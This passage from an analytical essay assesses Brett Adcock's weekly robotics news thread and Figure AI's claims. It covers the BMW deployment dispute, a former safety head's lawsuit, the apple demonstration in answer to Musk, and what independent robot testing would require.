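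Complaints like these add up to a case against AI roundups in general. An editor who has to publish quickly often does so before anyone outside the company has tested the product. A list has little room for qualifications. The editor hasn't used most of the products, so he or she borrows the companies' descriptions and adds superlatives to get people to open the thread. Exciting posts attract more attention than careful ones, which encourages the editor to keep writing exciting ones.

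The parts about lists and testing fit Adcock's thread best, as the Manus item showed. The part about speed fits less well, because a weekly editor has several days to look for doubts and can post a correction the following Sunday. The superlatives were mostly in his opening posts.

It is harder to say whether attention changed how he wrote. He asked readers to repost the thread, but he alternated the same two openings for months, so he doesn't seem to have been adjusting his wording to whatever spread best. He also had some reason to be accurate, because he wanted to recruit engineers, and good engineers are likely to notice nonsense about robots.

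### Adcock's record as a source

Criticism of Figure matters here only if it affects how far readers could trust Adcock's news. Figure's work for BMW is a good test because Adcock knew the facts and someone else who knew them gave a different account.

In February 2025 Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had signed BMW as its first commercial customer a year earlier and now had a "fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations". When Jason Del Rey of Fortune (2025) asked BMW about the fleet, spokesperson Steve Wilson said that only one Figure robot was working at the South Carolina plant at any time, and only outside production hours. It was practising a single job, picking up parts and placing them on a fixture for another kind of robot to weld together.

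Sometime in March, the robot began doing the same job during live production, still on its own. Early that month, Adcock told a conference that the robots were running at the plant every day. At the end of March, he posted a video of the production work and wrote, "This isn't a test". A second Figure robot stood idle in the video, and BMW wouldn't say whether it was there to take over or just for show.

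Adcock and Figure had not answered Fortune's questions when the article appeared on 6 April. On a generous reading of Adcock's post, several robots may have taken turns, which BMW did not rule out, and a robot that carries a part from container to fixture does complete one operation from end to end. But most people would take the post to mean that several robots were helping to build cars, when one robot at a time was practising. Figure was also reportedly trying to raise $1.5 billion that month, so it had a reason to make the partnership sound bigger.

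This is the most damaging evidence about Adcock as a source, because he could have checked the facts with his own staff. Nobody claimed that the partnership was fake, however, and these statements didn't come from a weekly thread. His laundry update that August was also much plainer. Still, readers had good reason to be wary of the Figure items in the thread. The case is weaker evidence about the other items, since Adcock had nothing obvious to gain from exaggerating a competitor's factory work.

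A *Forbes* profile in October 2026, quoted by Modern Robotics, made the broader criticism that the gap between what Figure's robots can do and what Adcock says they will do next "remains wide". That is a reason to doubt his forecasts, such as the one for the home test that slipped, but someone can be too hopeful about their own plans and still report other companies' news accurately. Modern Robotics adds that Figure has published few numbers on its robots' work for customers, which makes the gap harder for outsiders to judge.

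Some robotics researchers doubt the idea behind his promises. Adcock is betting that more data and computing power will make a single AI model good at almost any physical job. In September 2026, Figure agreed an initial $3.5 billion deal for computing power. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics thinks the expectation that more training data will solve the problem is fundamentally flawed. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun said in January that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful.

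Hurst's company competes with Figure, and the researchers disagree among themselves. The startup Physical Intelligence, for example, reported that its model nearly succeeded in loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not trained on. People who know the field don't all share Adcock's confidence, though their dispute doesn't show that he is wrong.

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, makes more serious accusations in a lawsuit he filed in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He says the company had dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to get a robot to market quickly. He also says he warned executives, including Adcock, that the robots were strong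 enough to fracture a human skull. Figure says it fired him for poor performance and will discredit his allegations in court. According to Modern Robotics, none of the claims had gone to trial by 6 December 2026.

The allegation most relevant to Adcock's honesty concerns Figure's investors. According to The Rundown Robotics, Gruendel says he presented a safety plan he had been asked to prepare for investors, and that the plan was "gutted" as the funding round closed. If a court found that Figure had shown investors one plan and followed another, readers would have much less reason to trust Adcock. So far, the only support for the allegation is the word of a former employee who was well placed to know but has a grievance, and the company denies it.

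The Rundown Robotics, a newsletter of short news items, included the accusations, Figure's denial and a few lines on why the case mattered, which shows that a roundup can carry bad news about a robot company. Adcock's latest known weekly thread appeared three months before the lawsuit, so there is no way to know how he would have handled it there.

### The apple on the moved table

In the thread's favour, it was free and saved readers the hours it takes to follow dozens of companies. This helped people who only wanted to know what companies had announced, though anyone who wanted to know whether the claims were true still had to find the original source. Adcock was also open about his interest in Figure, so readers could allow for it, though they had to guess how much.

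Some coverage of Adcock is openly admiring. Koetsier called the November 2026 announcements to Figure's staff "a bombshell that could redefine robotics as we know it". This enthusiasm rests on Adcock's own statements, so it isn't independent support for his claims.

A better defence is that Adcock answers doubts by showing his robots at work. At a summit on 18 November 2026, Musk said that humanoids couldn't do arbitrary tasks by themselves in unfamiliar places, and that a robot could lose track of an apple if someone moved the table. Adcock responded with a video five days later. *马斯克质疑机器人全靠摆拍！对手不服气* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, describes a Figure 03 robot picking up an apple on request and putting it back. Someone then moves the table and asks for the apple again, and the robot walks to the table's new position and picks it up.

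If no person was controlling the robot, the clip shows that it could handle Musk's example. A robot that only repeated stored movements would have reached for the apple's old position, so this one must have looked again and adjusted. The clip is also more convincing because a rival chose the task, whereas companies usually film whatever their robots do best. But if the robot had kept dropping the apple, Adcock could have ignored the challenge, and few people would have noticed.

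Müller writes in *Figure AI* that Musk chose the apple as an example to illustrate his criticism and that Adcock took the example literally. Passing that test doesn't refute Musk's general claim about unfamiliar places. 快科技 likewise points out that a 41-second video can't show that the robot would cope with every new setting.

One successful clip cannot show how reliable a robot is. A robot that succeeds only half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so a company with an unreliable robot can usually get a good video in an afternoon.

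The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has explained why such videos lead people to overestimate machines. In a 2017 essay on mistakes in predicting AI, he argued that people confuse performance with competence. They judge machines as they judge one another, so they take one good performance as a sign of much wider ability. When someone says that a photo shows people playing frisbee in a park, we can safely assume they also know roughly what shape a frisbee is and whether people can eat one. An image-labelling program of the time could write the same caption without any of this knowledge.

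Current AI models can easily answer the frisbee questions in Brooks's example, but his warning still applies to robots. Newsroom America reports that even advanced robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data. The mistake is easier to make with a humanoid robot because it looks like a person. A person who can fetch an apple from a moved table can almost certainly fetch a cup from a cupboard, but the clip doesn't show whether Figure's robot can.

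The weekly thread could have fed hype even when every word was true. If Adcock correctly reported that a robot had folded a towel, some readers would imagine a machine that could do all their laundry. A sentence about what the robot couldn't do would help prevent that.

Independent testing could answer many of the questions the apple clip leaves open. Outsiders would choose the rooms, objects and tasks, set the number of attempts beforehand, check that nobody was operating the robot remotely, and publish the failures along with the successes. Figure's own trials in rented homes met only some of these conditions. Unless Tesla lets outsiders run the Optimus demonstration Musk has promised, viewers will be no better able to check his robot than they were to check Adcock's.
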